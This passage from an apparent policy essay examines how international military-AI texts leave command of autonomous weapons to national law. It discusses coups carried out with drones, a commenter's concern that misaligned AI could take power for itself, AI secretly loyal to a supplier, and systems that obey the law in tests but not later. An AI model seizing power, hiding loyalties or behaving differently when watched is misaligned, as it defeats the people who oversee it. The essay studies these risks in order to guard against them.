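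A lawful reorganization can change who controls autonomous weapons far more than one unlawful order does. It is unclear how much this reorganization will change that, since the mission statement Vincent quotes is mostly about building and sustaining unmanned forces. But a state could put all its armed drones under a single general and still comply with all four texts.

### Unlawful orders and deactivation

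Paragraph J may not protect against commanders who have no right to give orders. It mentions deactivating systems in response to "unintended behavior", but a system that obeys the wrong person may be doing exactly what that person intends.

Suppose a colonel without authority sends forty armed drones to surround the parliament and let nobody out. Engineers designed the drones to seal off an area, and the drones do so without a fault, so their behavior is intended whether the standard is the intent of the designers or of the person in command. The government could fairly say that the state never intended this, but Paragraph J is about failures "in military AI capabilities", and the failure here was in the army's control over its colonel.

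A state can close part of this gap through design. Under Paragraph H, military AI should fulfill its intended functions, and an army could specify that one of these is to accept orders only from authorized commanders. Drones that obeyed an impostor with a stolen password would then have malfunctioned, and Paragraph J would apply. This helps less against a colonel who normally commands the drones, because a password identifies the person giving an order but does not show whether that person may give it.

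The colonel may also control the off-switch. If some drones refused to surround the parliament, their refusal would be behavior the colonel had not intended, and the colonel could cite Paragraph J to justify deactivating them and sending others. Even a loyal general with a switch might be too late. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that a military system may operate without communications and "faster than a commander can intervene".

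Human troops have a legal duty to refuse unlawful orders, but the four texts do not call for building that duty into machines. An article in Lawfare recalls an example from Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent in *Trump v. United States*, in which a president orders a Navy SEAL team to assassinate a political rival. The team's members would have a legal duty to refuse, whether or not the president would be immune from prosecution. The article contrasts them with "AI henchmen", AI agents trained to be loyal to the people they serve but with no built-in commitment to the law. The texts do not prevent an army from fielding such agents.

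### The case for leaving command to constitutions

One defense of the texts is that command is a matter for national constitutions, which differ widely among the endorsing states. In Germany, the defense minister commands the armed forces in peacetime, and the chancellor takes over when the country formally enters a state of defense. Morocco's supreme commander is its king, and Iceland has no army. A clause requiring approval from an elected head of government would have been awkward for Morocco, and most presidents would have disliked one requiring a vote in parliament.

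American officials took this view too. Madeline Mortelmans, the Pentagon official who closed the March 2024 plenary, told Breaking Defense that the process did not mean imposing US standards on countries with very different institutions.

The State Department's list of endorsers includes Kosovo as well as Cyprus, Greece, Romania, Slovakia and Spain, which did not recognize Kosovo at the time. They could endorse the same measures on testing and oversight because none had to accept another's right to command an army. The United States removed the sentence on nuclear weapons after it had put some governments off, which suggests that a more ambitious text could have lost support.

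This is a good reason for not choosing between a king and a chancellor, but a weaker one for not requiring lawful authority. A clause could require whoever orders the use of high-consequence AI to have the power to do so under the state's own law, and every endorser could meet this requirement under its own constitution. Paragraph 9(b) of the Blueprint, which most of the states in Seoul supported, comes close to this. But a rule that relies on national law gives little protection against people who can rewrite that law, as in the case of the colonels' decree.

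### The risk of concentrated power

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) gives a reason silence about command may matter more than it used to. Even dictators have needed soldiers to fight for them and officials to run the state, so anyone planning a coup had to win over many people or at least keep them from resisting. If AI systems can do the work of those soldiers and officials, a leader or a small group could seize power with very little help.

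The president who telephoned the squadron commander in the earlier example still needed that commander to agree. If software flew the drones and the president controlled it directly, the president would not need anyone's agreement. An international text could once leave command to national law by assuming that nobody could misuse an army without many people's cooperation, but that assumption is less safe when the army is made up of machines.

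How well this check has worked with human soldiers is debatable. Parsons (2025), in *Obedience to Civilian Authority Is Dangerous Too*, argues that people have mistaken the military's political neutrality for absolute obedience to civilian authority, when in some extraordinary circumstances neutrality requires disobedience. If officers share this misunderstanding, replacing them with software would remove less protection than the coup argument implies. Armed forces still need people to arm, refuel and repair their drones, and those people can refuse, but there are fewer of them each time a machine takes over a job.

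A commenter replying to the paper on the forum LessWrong concedes that if AI systems seized a country and handed it to the person who ordered the coup, this would be some evidence that they do what people want. But the commenter thinks such a coup would also make it very easy for misaligned AI systems, which have goals of their own, to take power for themselves. The coup's leader would have to trust the AI with seizing power and could not easily use other people to control it. If so, putting one person in sole command of an AI force also weakens the protection against malfunctions that Paragraph J is meant to provide.

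The leaders best placed to misuse an AI force often have the most influence over national law. This is a problem for anyone who accepts the points above but would leave command to constitutions and the remedy to national law. An international text would give other governments and the leaders' own officers a standard to cite, although it would not stop the leaders.

### Proposals to divide or limit command

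Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose that no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup. They also want governments to buy military AI from several suppliers, which would limit the damage if one supplier's systems were secretly loyal to someone. A state could divide control by splitting its autonomous forces among several commanders, or by requiring three officials to approve any order to more than a certain number of drones. The Pentagon already requires three approvals before it fields certain autonomous weapons, but these approvals don't concern particular operations.

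The main objection to dividing control is delay. A base under missile attack may have seconds to respond, and a country whose approvers were dead or out of contact might be unable to defend itself. An exemption for defensive systems would help, but governments can interpret "defensive" very broadly. Dividing control also achieves little if one leader appoints all the approvers. A leader who feared a rival's coup might even cite that fear to justify filling the posts with supporters.

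Another option is to require governments to notify the legislature. The bill by Senators Coons and Reed would let a congressional defense committee block certain exemptions for autonomous weapons. The bill concerns which weapons the Pentagon may have, but the same mechanism could apply to who commands them. For instance, a government might have to notify parliament a month before putting autonomous forces under a new commander. An international version could build on paragraph 23(a) of the Pathways, which suggests that states share information with one another on their "governance structures and oversight arrangements".

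A leader planning a coup would not send the notice, but requiring it might still have some value, because officers who received orders from a new commander could ask whether parliament knew. Governments would also object that publishing their command arrangements helps their enemies, though a confidential notice to a committee would partly meet that concern.

A more ambitious proposal would build the duty to refuse into the machines. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) call for AI agents that obey the law even when the people they serve want otherwise. They are most concerned about agents with state power, which "may be much more willing to follow unlawful orders" if nobody designs them to refuse. Herbosch, Latsonas and colleagues, in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, define the idea as covering both illegal orders and illegal means of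 carrying out lawful ones. The idea includes a policy proposal that the law should require such systems in certain settings.

This is the only proposal that would directly stop the drones around the parliament. It might not stop the minister who skipped the cabinet, because the minister's order looked like any other. The drones would need a way to check whether the cabinet had approved it. An army could give them access to a register of approvals, but then whoever controlled the register would have great power over the army.

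O'Keefe and colleagues want AI agents to bear legal duties without the full rights of legal persons. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) finds an analogy in Spain, whose law already recognizes entities without legal personality. Hernandez Delgado also examines the technical side, which is harder because a system might obey the law during tests and stop doing so later. Military commanders have the opposite worry, that a system will mistake a lawful order for an illegal one and refuse it in battle. The American appeals court had a similar concern about overly constrained models. A state could require a system to refuse only flagrantly unlawful orders, such as an order to attack the state's own legislature, but the system would then obey most unlawful orders.

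*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) proposes a ban on "AI generals", meaning AI systems that direct human soldiers. The proposal is aimed at language models and other generative AI that issue orders, make strategic recommendations or coordinate units. A ban that covered recommendations would probably prohibit decision-support software that armies already use and that the Pathways accept if it supports human judgment. A ban on orders alone would be easy to evade, because a tired staff that approves every recommendation is in effect taking orders from the program. Neither version would have stopped the minister, the president or the colonels, since a human gave the order in each case.
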